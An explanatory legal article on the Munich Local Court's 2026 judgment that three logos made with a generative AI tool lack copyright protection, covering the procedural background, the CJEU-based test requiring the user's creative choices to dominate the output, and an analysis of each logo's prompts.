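# The Munich ruling on copyright in AI-generated logos

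## What was the dispute about, and what did the court decide?

On 13 February 2026 the Munich Local Court (Amtsgericht München), a civil court of Germany's lowest tier, ruled that copyright does not protect three logos that the owner of a personal website had made with a generative AI tool. The court dismissed his lawsuit against an acquaintance who had copied the logos, because the owner had not made the creative choices in them. According to the court, copyright can still protect an AI-generated image if a person's creative contribution dominates the result.

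The case number is 142 C 9786/25. Bavaria's official database has the full German text, AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), with numbered paragraphs but without the parties' names.

### What copyright protects

Copyright gives the author of a creation control over what other people do with it. In Germany, the Copyright Act (Urheberrechtsgesetz, UrhG) sets the rules. Its official English translation, the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on Copyright and Related Rights* (1965), lists the author's rights from section 12 onward. Some are personal, such as the rights to decide whether to publish the creation, to be credited and to forbid distortions. Others are economic, and under these other people need the author's permission to copy the creation (section 16) or put it online (section 19a). These last two rights mattered in Munich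 because the acquaintance had copied the logos and shown them on a website.

These rights arise when the author creates the work, without registration. No office checks beforehand whether a picture qualifies, so the question often comes up only after somebody has copied it and its maker goes to court.

Copyright protects a creation only if it is a "work", a concept that EU law defines for all member states. Section 2(2) of the German Copyright Act limits works to "the author's own intellectual creations", and under section 7 the author is whoever created the work. The law firm RPC breaks the condition in section 2(2) into four elements, the first of which is that the result must come from "the creative, formative influence of a human being". A logo is applied art, meaning art made for a practical use, which section 2(1) no. 4 lists among the artistic works. It must meet the same condition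 as a novel or a song.

Generative AI makes it hard to identify what a person contributed to a picture. The user of an image generator types an instruction, called the prompt, and the system produces a picture, called the output. Many users then ask for changes, such as a different colour or a cleaner line, until the picture suits them. This is known as iterative prompting. The two men in the Munich case disagreed about whether the user's contribution amounts to a personal intellectual creation in the picture.

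### The logos, the copying and the lawsuit

The claimant made three logos with a tool identified in the published judgment only as "C". One shows a handshake between two people of different skin colour, together with a ringing bell. Another shows an envelope in front of a building with columns. The third shows a book bearing a section sign (§) floating in front of a laptop screen. He had given the tool instructions for each logo, some of them detailed and some step by step (paragraph 3). The published judgment does not reproduce the three annexes to his pleadings that contained the prompts, so outside readers know only the passages that the court quotes.

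The claimant put the logos on his personal website. The defendant, who knew him, copied all three without his consent and used them on his own website. On 3 July 2025 the claimant wrote to the defendant, demanding that he delete the logos and not publish them again. The letter had no effect, and the claimant sued.

The plaintiff asked for an injunction forbidding the defendant to publish the logos, or parts of them, on his website or any other public platform without consent, with a fine of up to 1,000 euros for each breach. He also asked for an order to delete the logos from the website without delay. He did not claim damages or a licence fee. He relied on section 97(1) of the Copyright Act, which lets a copyright owner demand that an infringer stop and not infringe again.

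According to the judgment, it was settled that the defendant had copied the logos without consent. The parties disagreed about whether the logos were works under copyright law. The claimant argued that they were, comparing the AI tool to a sculptor's chisel. The defendant argued that they were not, because the user of such a tool only supplies ideas or places an order. If he was right, there was no copyright to infringe, even though he had taken the logos without asking.

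### Why a local court heard the case

The court valued the dispute at 10,000 euros. German civil cases start in a local court or a regional court (Landgericht), depending mainly on how much is at stake. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *Which country's court is responsible?*, local courts normally hear cases worth up to 10,000 euros, which puts the logo case just within their limit.

The figure is new, though. The Bavarian Supreme Court (BayObLG) explained in paragraph 19 of *Kompetenzstreit und Bindungswirkung eines fehlerhaften Verweisungsbeschlusses* (2026) that the limit was 5,000 euros until the end of 2025, and that cases already pending by then keep the old limit. The date the claimant filed his suit is not public, but the local court issued an order on the value of the case on 18 September 2025, so the case must have been pending by then. It was therefore worth twice what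 a local court could ordinarily hear, and belonged in a regional court.

The case stayed in the local court because the defendant did not object to its jurisdiction. Under section 39 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a court that lacks jurisdiction acquires it if the defendant argues the merits at the hearing without objecting. According to the European e-Justice Portal, this applies in a local court only if the judge has first pointed out the lack of jurisdiction. Paragraph 14 of the judgment records that the defendant received this notice and still argued the merits.

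In a local court one judge decides, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *National ordinary courts*. The parties can appear there without a lawyer, while in a regional court they must have one, according to *Bürgernahe und leistungsfähige Justiz in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026), by the justice ministry of the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. The logo case therefore came before a single judge, in a type of court that spends much of its time on rent and family matters, though lawyers well beyond Munich have since written about the question it raised.

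### A lawsuit between acquaintances

The two men had already argued about whether AI products can have copyright. The claimant then told the defendant about the logos and where they were, and warned him that using them without permission could lead to a lawsuit. The defendant then used them. The judge thought this looked at least partly like an arrangement to get their argument settled, and paragraphs 15 and 16 consider whether the court should settle it.

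German courts hear a claim only if the claimant has a legitimate interest in a ruling (Rechtsschutzbedürfnis). For claims like these, the claimant normally need only plausibly assert a right against the defendant and say that the defendant has not honoured it. A court may refuse to hear the claim only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the suit is a nuisance or pursues an improper purpose. The judge stressed restraint even then, because a court that refuses too readily denies people their constitutional right to a judge.

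The judge accepted that much pointed to an academic motive, and remarked that courts do not exist to write legal opinions for the parties. But both men said at the hearing that they also needed to settle a real dispute over the use of these images, and the judge could not refute this. An improper purpose would have made the claim inadmissible only if it had been the sole purpose. The judge could not establish that, so the claim was admissible.

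The Decoder's news report *German court denies copyright protection for AI-generated logos* says the court suggested that the parties sued "primarily out of academic curiosity". But in paragraph 16 of the ruling, the judge wrote that they seemed to be litigating "also" out of academic interest. The difference matters a little, because a suit brought only to obtain an opinion might have failed at this stage, without the court addressing copyright.

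Given this background, the claimant may have written some of his prompts with a judge in mind. The court made no finding on whether he did. The background does not weaken the legal reasoning, because the two sides argued opposite positions at length.

### The outcome

The court dismissed the claim in full because the logos are not protected works of applied art, so the claimant has no rights under section 97(1) (paragraph 17). In the court's assessment, his prompts had left the design decisions largely to the AI tool. The court therefore did not need to consider whether the defendant's use would otherwise have been an infringement.

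The claimant must also pay the costs of the case under section 91 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, which normally requires the loser to pay the court fees and the winner's necessary expenses. The judgment does not state the amount. The defendant may collect the costs before the judgment becomes final, but the claimant can prevent this by depositing security of 110 per cent of the amount, unless the defendant deposits security himself.

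### Which court it was, and how far its ruling reaches

Germany's ordinary courts have four tiers. Section 12 of the Courts Constitution Act (available in English from WIPO Lex) lists them in ascending order, and the European e-Justice Portal describes how appeals move between them. The system for a civil dispute of this kind is as follows.

| Court | German name | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Local court | Amtsgericht | Hears smaller claims first, with one judge |
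| Regional court | Landgericht | Hears larger claims first, and appeals from local courts |
| Higher regional court | Oberlandesgericht | Hears appeals from regional courts |
| Federal Court of Justice | Bundesgerichtshof | Court of last resort |

Munich's local court (Amtsgericht) decided the case, and any report that attributes the decision to the Regional Court Munich I (Landgericht München I) is mistaken. The two are easy to confuse in English because translators use "district court" for both. The Decoder attributes the logo ruling to a "German district court", and a litigation tracker lists it as HLC's *Copyrightability of AI-generated logos (District Court Munich)*. The case number, 142 C 9786/25, identifies the type of court because "C" marks a civil case in a local court, whereas a regional court uses "O" for cases that start there and "S" for appeals.

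The mix-up is understandable because the Regional Court Munich I sits in the same city and also decides AI cases. In case 42 O 763/25, LG München I (2026) ordered a defendant to stop copying songs to train a music-generating AI model. Disputes over AI training concern what a developer may do with other people's protected works, which is a different question from the one about the logos. Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright Judicial Landscape in Germany* (2026) therefore covers the protection of AI output under a separate heading.

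The judgment decides the dispute between these two men and binds no other court. Another judge at the same court could decide the next logo case differently. Under section 1 of the Courts Constitution Act, judges are independent and subject only to the law, and GrafLegal's *Guide to German Civil Litigation* notes that strictly speaking they need not follow even the Federal Court of Justice. In practice they usually follow the higher courts, but this ruling came from a local court, which has no such standing.

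Any influence the ruling has must come from its reasoning. Lawyers have certainly read the ruling, since the official text lists eight legal journals and reference services that carry it, including the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, a general law weekly.

### Was there an appeal?

The claimant could have appealed to the Regional Court Munich I, which regularly reviews the local court's judgments (e.g. LG München I, 2026). An appeal from a local court normally requires the loser to have more than a set sum at stake. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Zuständigkeitsstreitwerts der Amtsgerichte* (2025) raised that sum from 600 to 1,000 euros at the start of 2026, but the claimant had 10,000 euros at stake, more than either figure.

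After an appeal to the regional court, a case can go to the Federal Court of Justice only with permission. If the regional court refuses permission, a party can challenge the refusal only if more than 25,000 euros is at stake (20,000 under the old rule). The logo dispute involved 10,000 euros, so a refusal by the regional court would have been final.

No sign of an appeal has turned up, but the ruling may not be final. The official text as it stood in July 2026 lists no appeal court, and the March case summary in CMS's *Anonymous creator of AI-generated logos and operator of personal website* (2026) records only that the court had announced its judgment. An appeal is due within one month of service of the full judgment. Under section 517 of the Code of Civil Procedure, that month begins at the latest five months after the court announces its decision, so an appeal could have been filed as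 late as mid-August 2026, after both records. Any appeal might also still be undecided, since about fourteen months passed between the local and regional court judgments in the apartment case.

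## Which legal test did the court apply?

The court applied a threshold of its own, under which the creative elements of the prompting must dominate the output. The German Copyright Act has no special rule for pictures that people make with AI, so the judge had to work out a test from general copyright law. The reasoning, in paragraphs 18 to 23 of the judgment, starts from the case law of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and then turns to what German lawyers have written about AI.

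### Two requirements from EU law

EU law defines what a work is, so a German court has to use the CJEU's definition. AG München took that definition from the CJEU's *Cofemel* judgment (C-683/17, 2019) in paragraph 18 of its ruling.

In that case, the fashion company G-Star accused its competitor Cofemel of copying its jeans, sweatshirts and T-shirts. The Portuguese Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether copyright protects such designs only if they have some special aesthetic or artistic quality. The CJEU set out two requirements (paragraph 29). The object must be original, meaning that it is its author's own intellectual creation, and only the elements that express this creation count as a work.

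Under paragraph 30 of *Cofemel*, an object is original if and only if it reflects its author's personality by expressing free and creative choices. The Munich judge adopted this rule. Whether a logo is a work therefore depends on whether a person made such choices, not on how attractive it is. Under paragraph 31, an object is not original if technical considerations, rules or other constraints left no room for creative freedom.

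The requirement of expression concerns what other people can perceive. In paragraphs 32 to 34, the CJEU explained that an object must be identifiable with sufficient precision and objectivity, because authorities and competitors need to know exactly what copyright covers. It relied on *Levola Hengelo*, an earlier case about the taste of a cheese, which is not objective enough because it depends on the sensations of the person eating. A logo stored as an image file easily meets the requirement. The Munich judge did not cite these paragraphs, but very similar wording appears later in the Munich test.

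Under paragraph 35 of *Cofemel*, the extent of protection also does not depend on how much creative freedom the author exercised. A court therefore cannot give a picture a narrower copyright because the human contribution was modest. The user has no copyright in the picture unless it is a work, in which case its author has the same rights as any other author.

### Football fixtures and user interfaces

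In paragraph 20 the judge used two older CJEU rulings to explain what a free and creative choice is.

The CJEU's *Football Dataco v Yahoo* (2012), case C-604/10, was about the annual fixture lists of the English and Scottish football leagues. The leagues' companies claimed rights in the lists, while Yahoo and several other firms wanted to use them without paying. The planners who drew up the lists followed "golden rules", such as one against giving any club three home matches in a row, and tried to accommodate around 200 requests from clubs each season. A specialist worked through the conflicts with the help of a computer program. In the 2008/2009 season the planners made 56 changes in the final stage alone. The English judge who first heard the case found that the process took judgment and skill at every stage and was nothing like compiling a telephone directory.

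Even so, the CJEU held that labour and skill do not justify copyright by themselves (paragraph 42). A database is original if its author makes free and creative choices in selecting or arranging the data, and so gives it a "personal touch" (paragraph 38). The CJEU left the final assessment to the English courts, but added that the planning procedures would not suffice unless the selection or arrangement of the data also showed some originality (paragraph 44).

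The Munich judge adopted the "personal touch" test and applied it to prompting. Under paragraph 20, the claimant's prompts must both express his creative abilities through free and creative choices and thereby give the output his personal touch. If a prompt is imaginative but leaves no trace of its author in the picture, the picture is not that person's work.

The rule about technical function comes from the CJEU's 2010 judgment in *Bezpečnostní softwarová asociace* (*BSA*), case C-393/09. A Czech court had asked whether the copyright in a computer program also covers its graphic user interface. The CJEU said it does not, but that an interface can be a work in its own right if it is the author's own intellectual creation (paragraph 46). To decide this, a court must look at how the designer arranged all the components, but components that differ only in their technical function do not count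 (paragraph 48).

According to paragraph 49, if a component's function dictates its form, there are so few ways to carry out the idea that nobody can separate it from its expression. Copyright in the form would then be a monopoly on the idea, and copyright does not protect ideas.

The Munich judge concluded from *BSA* that the AI's technical functions must not determine the design, and that the claimant must have expressed his creative spirit in it in an original way. The judge cited no particular paragraph, and *BSA* fits the case only loosely. The purpose of the interface in *BSA* limited what its designer could do, whereas an artist could draw a logo with a handshake and a bell in countless ways. The difficulty in Munich was that the software, rather than the claimant, might have chosen among them. *BSA* supports the principle that only free choices count, but it does not establish how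 many of the choices in an AI-generated picture must be the user's.

### From EU law to AI output

The judge consulted German legal writing on that question. German courts often cite journal articles and commentaries, which are handbooks that explain a statute section by section. These do not bind a court, but a court can use them to learn what specialists think about a point that no higher court has decided.

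Most of paragraph 19 follows a passage by Dreyer in a commentary on copyright law, the *Heidelberger Kommentar* (5th edition, 2025). The judge described the view there as correct and probably the prevailing one. According to Dreyer, protection depends on how much creative influence a person still exercises even though software controls the process. The person can exercise it during the prompting, step by step, or afterwards by intervening in the AI's result. In either case the influence must affect the design of the specific work, and the output must reflect the personality of the person who wrote the prompts. If software controls the generation entirely, neither copyright nor a related right protects the output. (A related right protects certain performances and products without requiring a work.)

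In one of Dreyer's examples, a person may exercise enough influence through "sufficiently individual" presettings when programming the process that creates the specific product. *Requirements for Copyright Protection for AI-generated Content*, a commentary by the law firm TCI Law, calls this unclear and notes that the example would rarely matter in practice if it means helping to program the AI system itself. A wider reading seems possible, since the German text refers to programming the process behind one specific product, which could also describe a user who sets up an elaborate procedure for a single picture. The ambiguity did not affect the Munich ruling, because the claimant based his case on his prompts.

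At the start of paragraph 21, the judge quoted a formula from a June 2022 article by Michael Olbrich, Christian V. Bongers and Johannes Pampel in the intellectual property journal GRUR. It requires the use of the AI model to be closer to an aid than to an independent instrument of creation. *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, credits this phrase to the court, but the article had used it more than three years earlier, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The judge introduced the formula as figurative, and it is hard to apply as a test because it offers no way to measure how close to an aid a given use of AI is.

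Matthias Leistner, a law professor and one of the editors of the same journal, gives a more precise formula in his survey of AI copyright cases around the world in GRUR (2025). As the judge reproduced it, the input must shape the output in a sufficiently objective and clearly identifiable way. The judge added in brackets that the output is the "expression" of the creation, which links the formula to the EU requirement that a work consist of elements that express its author's creation.

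Wolters Kluwer sees a closer link and reads the passage as applying the rule from the cheese case to the prompt. On that reading, users have not objectively defined the output if their prompt is so vague that the AI could satisfy it in countless ways. The similar wording makes this plausible, but the judge cited only Leistner, and the two rules serve different purposes. The rule from the cheese case lets outsiders know what copyright protects, while Leistner's formula is about connecting what they see to a person's input. Every line and colour of a logo can be definite even when nobody can tell which of its features came from the user.

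The Munich judge applied the ordinary concept of a work to the facts of the case. Leistner and Jussen (2025) take a similar approach in *The Flattening of Creative Industries?*. They argue that existing copyright principles can deal with things that people and AI make together, and they develop groups of cases to help courts assess them individually.

### The court's own threshold

In the court's view, the input shapes the output enough if the creative elements of the prompting dominate the output so strongly that the whole object counts as its author's own original creation. The German wording ("jedenfalls, aber auch erst dann") makes this condition both sufficient and necessary. The judge set out this test in the last sentence of paragraph 21 without citing anyone. The third headnote, part of the summary printed above the judgment, repeats it almost word for word.

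Requiring a contribution to dominate the work goes further than Leistner's formula, which uses the verb "prägen" (to shape something or give it its character). Several influences can shape the same thing. For example, a director and a composer can both shape a film, but the director's contribution dominates only if it outweighs the composer's.

Suppose a user specifies an unusual composition in detail and leaves the lines, colours and textures to the AI. The composition is clearly recognisable in the picture, so the user may well have shaped the picture in Leistner's sense. But the user's choices are much less likely to dominate the picture, because the AI determined most of what a viewer sees.

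The word "dominate" in this sentence could be read as mere emphasis. The judge presented domination as an explanation of Leistner's formula, not as an extra requirement, and the sentence ends with the familiar EU standard of the author's own creation. But when assessing the handshake logo, the judge did weigh the two contributions against each other and found that the AI's technical activity largely outweighed the claimant's creative influence (paragraph 27). In the passages the judge relied on, the CJEU asks whether the author made free and creative choices, not whether these outweigh everything else in the object. It is therefore unclear whether EU law allows the stricter test.

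The threshold also applies to the object as a whole, whereas the CJEU told national courts in *BSA* to determine which components of an interface are original. If a user designed one figure in a picture in detail and the AI generated the background, a court following the CJEU's approach could ask whether the figure is a work by itself. The Munich judge did not discuss that possibility.

Taken literally, the threshold counts only creative elements introduced through prompting. The judge can hardly have meant to exclude other contributions, having accepted in paragraph 19 that a person can also intervene in the AI's result afterwards. Someone who redraws half of a generated logo by hand should not be worse off than someone who only writes prompts. The wording is probably narrow because the dispute was about prompts.

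The judge wrote that there could be no question of the claimant's creative influence having shaped the handshake logo, the one he had worked on longest with the AI. The claimant would therefore have failed Leistner's formula too, so the difference between shaping and dominating did not affect the outcome for that logo.

### What does not count

The judge also ruled out several things as grounds for protection, most of them in paragraph 22.

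General, open-ended instructions are not enough, even if there are many of them and they gradually change the output, because they leave the design decisions to the AI. If a user asks ten times for a more elegant picture, the AI determines each time what elegance looks like. Wolters Kluwer connects this to an older principle that ideas and styles are free for everyone to use, which the Federal Court of Justice applied to the style of the painter Emil Nolde. A user who asks for a modern style contributes an idea, but copyright protects only the specific form given to it.

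Selecting one output from several suggestions is not enough on its own either (paragraph 19). In *Football Dataco*, the CJEU treated selection as a possible source of originality, but that case concerned databases. Copyright in a database protects only its structure, meaning the selection and arrangement of the contents, and not the contents themselves. Choosing one of four logos does not change the chosen logo's design. Following Dreyer, the judge accepted that selection can support a claim if the person also influenced the design in other ways, for instance through the presettings.

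The claimant said he had used a paid premium version of the AI tool, which the judge called completely irrelevant. The claimant also pointed to the value the court had set for the dispute, but that figure reflects his interest in stopping the defendant and has no bearing on who designed the logos.

Time and care do not create a work either. The judge reasoned that mere craft does not reflect a person's personality, however laborious or expensive it is, and that copyright protects the result of creative activity, not investment, time or diligence. The judge cited another German commentary, by Dreier, Schulze and Raue, but could equally have cited paragraph 42 of *Football Dataco*. The rule does not count against careful users, because a long prompt may contain creative choices that a short one lacks, and the user can rely on those choices.

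As TCI Law points out, this last rule applies only to copyright. Some related rights protect investment, including a database maker's right. The football leagues also claimed that right in *Football Dataco*, but the English courts rejected the claim.

### The test as a series of questions

A reader can turn the court's reasoning into four questions, although the judgment itself contains no checklist. Copyright protects the output only if the answer to all four is yes.

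1. Did a person influence how this particular output looks, or did software control its generation entirely? (paragraph 19)
2. Did the person do so through free and creative choices? General instructions do not count, and neither do features that the AI's technical functions determined. (paragraphs 18, 20 and 22)
3. Can an outsider clearly identify those choices in the output? (paragraphs 20 and 21)
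4. Do they dominate the output, so that the whole can be regarded as that person's own original creation? (paragraph 21)

None of the answers depends on the price of the tool or the time spent on the prompt. Under paragraph 23, the person claiming copyright must prove that there was a creative intellectual creation.

Suppose a bakery owner asks an image generator for a friendly logo with some bread in it. The request influences the picture, which might otherwise contain no bread, but it fails at the second question because the AI decides what the bread and the rest of the logo look like. Now suppose the owner specifies the position and shape of each letter in the bakery's name, and describes how the letters should twist together to form a plaited loaf. If the output follows this description, the owner has a good argument on the first three questions. The fourth would depend on how much of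 the logo's appearance comes from the lettering and how much the AI added.

Fritz (2025), in *Understanding authorship in Artificial Intelligence-assisted works*, also proposes four steps based on European copyright law, but divides the problem differently. The steps are to identify who took part in the creation, what kind of AI system they used, whether they exercised enough subjective judgment in composing the work, and whether they had adequate control over its execution. The Munich judge did not treat control as a separate requirement, but a user who leaves the design decisions to the AI would probably fail Fritz's control step as well.

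## Why did none of the three logos pass?

All three logos failed because the claimant's prompts described what kind of logo he wanted but left its appearance to the AI. AG München assessed each logo in paragraphs 25 to 27, starting with the one he had contributed to least. As TCI Law notes, the claimant had documented his prompting steps and presented them in court, so the judge could examine what he had typed.

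The claimant argued that he had turned a work already formed in his head into a real image (paragraph 7), either through a single, carefully prepared prompt or by repeatedly revising the AI's results. The envelope logo tests the first method and the handshake logo tests the second, while the laptop logo involved very little of either. In *Skating between human magic and machine, the fragile fate of generative AI*, a commentary for the copyright blog IPKat, Jenkins (2026) calls this range of prompting "almost certainly party-engineered". Nothing in the judgment confirms that, although it would explain why the three logos suit the legal question so well.

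The judge did not say which step of the test each logo failed, but the reasoning points to the answers in the last column.

| Logo | What the claimant asked for | What he left to the AI | Court's finding | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop and book (para. 25) | A "simple but unusual" logo for a website with legal texts | Apparently everything visible | No recognisable creative decision | Free and creative choices |
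| Envelope and building (para. 26) | A modern, minimal, flat design with navy as a base colour | Largely the choice of shapes and further colours | Descriptions mostly too general, creative design left to the AI | Free and creative choices |
| Handshake and bell (para. 27) | A handshake merged with a bell, then skin colours and other changes | The original drawing, and how to carry out most of the changes | The AI's activity largely outweighed his influence | Free and creative choices, and dominance over the output |

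### The laptop and the floating book

The claimant's instruction for this logo was a two-line description asking for a "simple but unusual" logo for a website where people can read legal texts. The judge saw no creative decision in it that could have influenced the output. This finding followed from the claimant's own account and did not depend on disputed evidence.

The judge's summary of the prompt doesn't mention a laptop, a book or a section sign. If the summary is complete, the AI added all three and made the book float in front of the screen. The claimant influenced the picture by supplying the subject, but he did not choose the section sign. The AI produced it because people commonly associate it with law.

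The word "unusual" concerns creativity, but with it he only asked the AI to be inventive. A floating book may well be an unusual way to advertise legal texts, but on this evidence the idea came from the AI. The claim therefore failed because the judge found no free and creative choices by him, and so had none whose influence on the output could be weighed.

### The envelope and the columned building

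For the second logo, the claimant wrote a prompt of 1,700 characters, probably a little under 300 words. Nobody disputed that he had "formulated and tested" it. The judge gave him no credit for the effort, because effort is irrelevant to copyright, and turned to the prompt's content.

The judgment quotes five passages from the prompt, about 400 characters in total, so roughly three quarters of the text is not public. None of the passages mentions an envelope or a building with columns, so outside readers cannot tell whether the claimant asked for these or the AI chose them. The judge wrote that the descriptions were "for the most part" general, which suggests that some were more definite. The missing text is a reason for caution in using this logo as a precedent for long prompts.

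Most of the quoted wording is general. The claimant asked for "an original, abstract logo" that should be "modern, minimal, and distinctly original", in the style "Clean flat design with custom geometric abstraction". According to the judge, such descriptions allow no conclusion about what the output will look like. That is slightly too strong for the last phrase, because flat design is a recognisable style without shading or depth, which would rule out a photorealistic envelope. But many different logos would still fit the description.

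The claimant also asked for "clear evidence of creative interpretation". This sounds as though he had a copyright court in mind, which fits Jenkins's suspicion. The request did not help him, because he was asking the AI to do the interpreting, so any such evidence in the logo would show what the AI contributed.

Another part of the prompt lists six ways to represent "Communication or alerts": "waves, motion lines, rays, concentric circles, pulsing forms, or unfolding shapes". The claimant thought of these possibilities, but the word "or" left the choice among them to the AI. If the finished logo contains rays, he did not decide to use them instead of waves. The list narrowed the AI's options only slightly. It leaves out megaphones and telephones, for example, but "unfolding shapes" alone covers an enormous number of forms, and the passage does not specify the size, number or position of any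 element.

The menu also weakens his argument that the work already existed in his head, because a person with a finished image in mind would know whether it contained circles or rays.

The only exact specification in the quoted passages is a colour, "deep navy (#003366)". The code identifies one of about 16.8 million possible shades by the strength of its red, green and blue components, each on a scale from 0 to 255. This shade has no red, 51 of green and 102 of blue.

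The judge nevertheless cited it as an example of a decision left to the AI, apparently because the same sentence allows "others if you deem them a good fit". The claimant named navy only as a base colour and, in the quoted passage, did not specify which parts of the logo should be navy. The AI therefore had to decide where to use it and what to combine it with.

Even a firm instruction to use this shade would have helped him little. On 4 December 2025, ten weeks before the Munich judgment, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, decided two joined furniture cases known as *Mio/konektra*. The CJEU's press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), explains that some free choices are still not creative, because they do not bear the imprint of the author's personality by giving the object a unique appearance. Navy is a common colour for logos,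 and #003366 belongs to the "web-safe" palette of 216 colours that early web designers used, so it is hard to see how the shade alone could give a logo a unique appearance.

In practice, image generators also often fail to produce the colour that a code specifies. *GenColorBench* (2025), a benchmark for colour accuracy, found that leading models had significant difficulty following precise colour specifications. *NumColor* (2026) tested an unmodified version of the image generator FLUX on about 9,800 prompts from this benchmark that gave colours as numerical codes. FLUX produced the right colour only 13.82 per cent of the time. The scoring distinguished just 13 broad categories, so random guessing would have achieved 7.7 per cent.

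These results may not apply to the claimant's tool, whose name is not public. He also wrote "deep navy", which may have influenced the picture more than the code did. But the results show why a court should not treat a precise instruction as proof of precise control, and must also check whether the feature appears in the picture.

The claimant's testing of the prompt could have mattered more than the prompt's length. A user who runs a prompt many times and rewrites it after each result may learn which words produce which shapes, and so gain some control over the picture even with general wording. The judge treated the testing only as time spent, and the judgment does not report what the claimant changed between versions or why. Without that information, there is little evidence that he did more than continue until he liked a result, which is close to selecting one of the AI's suggestions.

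Looking at the prompt as a whole, the judge found that the AI had done the creative design and compared the prompt to a written order to a human developer. Wolters Kluwer agrees, and calls a prompt that only lists requirements a "briefing", however long it is. Judging by the passages that are public, this seems right. Even if the navy counted as a creative choice, one colour could hardly dominate a logo whose shapes the AI had chosen.

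### The handshake and the bell

The claimant had a better case for the third logo, because he kept working on it after seeing the first results. In his opening prompt, he asked for a logo for an app that notifies people about jobs. He wanted a handshake and a bell icon, with the bell symbolising an incoming notification, in a style and colours that were "trustworthy and rather simple". He also told the AI to adapt the two shapes "to form something unique and creative, intermix them!"

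This prompt names both motifs that appear in the logo, but the judge found that it only described the requirements for a commissioned work. The claimant asked for the shapes to be intermixed without specifying how, and so left the design problem to the AI. The clasped hands might form the body of the bell, for example, or the bell might hang from one of the cuffs. Such a choice could have been the creative core of the logo. The claimant's contribution at this stage was the idea of combining a symbol of agreement with a symbol of notification, and copyright does not protect ideas.

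The AI suggested four versions and the claimant picked one, but that choice alone was not enough for copyright protection. He then asked for changes. Paragraph 27 quotes seven of these instructions but does not give their total number or order.

The judge described the changes as largely "handwerklich", a word that refers to a craft or trade. TCI Law translates it as "manual" where it appears earlier in the judgment, which is confusing because writing prompts isn't manual labour in the usual sense. The judge meant that these steps required routine skill, not creativity. That description fits some instructions better than others.

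**Repairs of errors.** The claimant told the AI that "those finger must be white skinned, please" and asked it to recreate an image that "seems to be broken". The request to recreate the image contains no design decision. The correction to the fingers depends on one, because white fingers are only correct if somebody has already decided which hand should be white. The claimant had probably decided this in an earlier prompt and was now enforcing it, which gives some support to his comparison with a sculptor who checks each stage of a statue against the idea behind it. But the repair adds nothing to the earlier decision, so its value depends on whether that decision was creative.

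Some of the claimant's requests left the design choices to the AI. The clearest example is "make the bell look more artistic". The AI had to decide what would make a bell artistic, and the claimant would presumably have accepted ornaments, a different outline or a looser style of drawing. He also asked for "a more realistic touch to the hands, adding details", without naming any details. His request for hands that were "a bit more filigree", meaning more delicate, gave a direction, but the AI still chose which lines to change and how.

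He also asked whether the AI could make the white hand "more feminin". This comes closer to a specific request because it affects who appears in the picture. But he did not specify how to show this, which left that to the AI. It could have used slimmer fingers or longer nails, for example.

The judge called these further instructions largely technical and open-ended. These two objections are hard to reconcile, because a technical instruction leaves little room for creativity, while an open-ended one leaves a lot, which the AI then fills. A request for a more artistic bell hardly seems technical. The objection that the requests were open-ended is much stronger, and it applies to all four. Potter Clarkson's *A German court rules that AI-generated designs do not benefit from copyright* summarises this part of the ruling similarly, saying that the later prompts asked for changes but left their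 design to the AI.

Only one of the seven quoted instructions, about the skin colours of the two hands, told the AI fairly exactly what to show. It is the claimant's best argument for copyright in any of the logos.

### Was the choice of skin colours creative?

The claimant asked for "the hand in the suite [suit] sleeve" to have darker skin and the hand without one to have whiter skin, "to represent diversity". The judge accepted that some instructions were detailed and quoted this one as the example, but found no free and creative influence in it.

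One can reasonably argue the opposite. A logo for a job app didn't need hands with different skin colours, since both could have had the same skin colour or no natural colour. The claimant decided which hand would be darker and left only the exact shades to the AI. The difference is visible in the logo, so it should satisfy the requirement that the input be clearly identifiable in the output. The judge also identifies the logo by this feature in paragraph 2 and in the heading above paragraph 27. That is only weak evidence of the feature's importance, because the claimant's application used the same description and the judge may have adopted it.

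His reason for the choice also helps a little. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, quotes the court's statement that an author's intentions belong to the realm of ideas, and that copyright protects them only if the author has expressed them in the work. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art* cites paragraph 75 of the same judgment, under which a court may consider intentions expressed in the object but may not treat them as decisive. A court could take the claimant's intention into account because a viewer can see that the logo shows people of different skin colours without reading the prompt.

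The request for a more feminine hand strengthens the case. Together, the two instructions produce a handshake between a darker-skinned person in a suit and a lighter-skinned person who is probably a woman. As far as the quoted prompts show, the claimant had not told the AI beforehand whose hands to draw, so its first version was not mistaken, and Wolters Kluwer is wrong to call both requests technical corrections of what the machine had proposed. The judge was more careful and spoke of correction only for obvious errors.

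Under EU law, modest creative choices can be enough for copyright. In *Painer*, a 2011 case about portrait photographs, the CJEU accepted that photographers can give a portrait their "personal touch" through decisions in setting up, shooting and developing it, according to The IPKat (2011). Jenkins raises the same case when asking how copyright should treat seemingly low levels of creativity in prompting. Potter Clarkson wonders whether another court might have found enough human creativity in the refinement of the handshake logo. This is plausible, since a Chinese court has already credited a user's repeated prompting, along with manual editing, according to *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025).

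The Munich judge answered that the claimant had at most a minor influence on individual features, which the AI had already shaped. The claimant's own wording supports this. He referred to "the hand in the suite sleeve", so the sleeve was evidently already in the picture, and he didn't ask for one in any of the quoted prompts. The AI had also drawn the hands, their grip and the bell. The claimant's instruction changed the colour of two areas in that drawing. If he had swapped the colours, the logo would have kept the same outlines and composition and represented diversity just as well.

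Several specific changes might still add up to a creative contribution, since paragraph 19 accepts that a person can influence the output step by step. But the quoted prompts contain only one specific change, or two if the feminine hand counts. The test requires the user's creative elements to dominate the output, and recolouring two hands was unlikely to meet it.

The fact that the AI had drawn the hands first is a less convincing argument against the claimant. According to the CJEU press release, an author may use existing shapes, and one who takes inspiration from an existing object can have copyright in the new creative elements. On that approach, a court would ask whether the choice of skin colours was creative in its own right. The Munich judge did not ask this.

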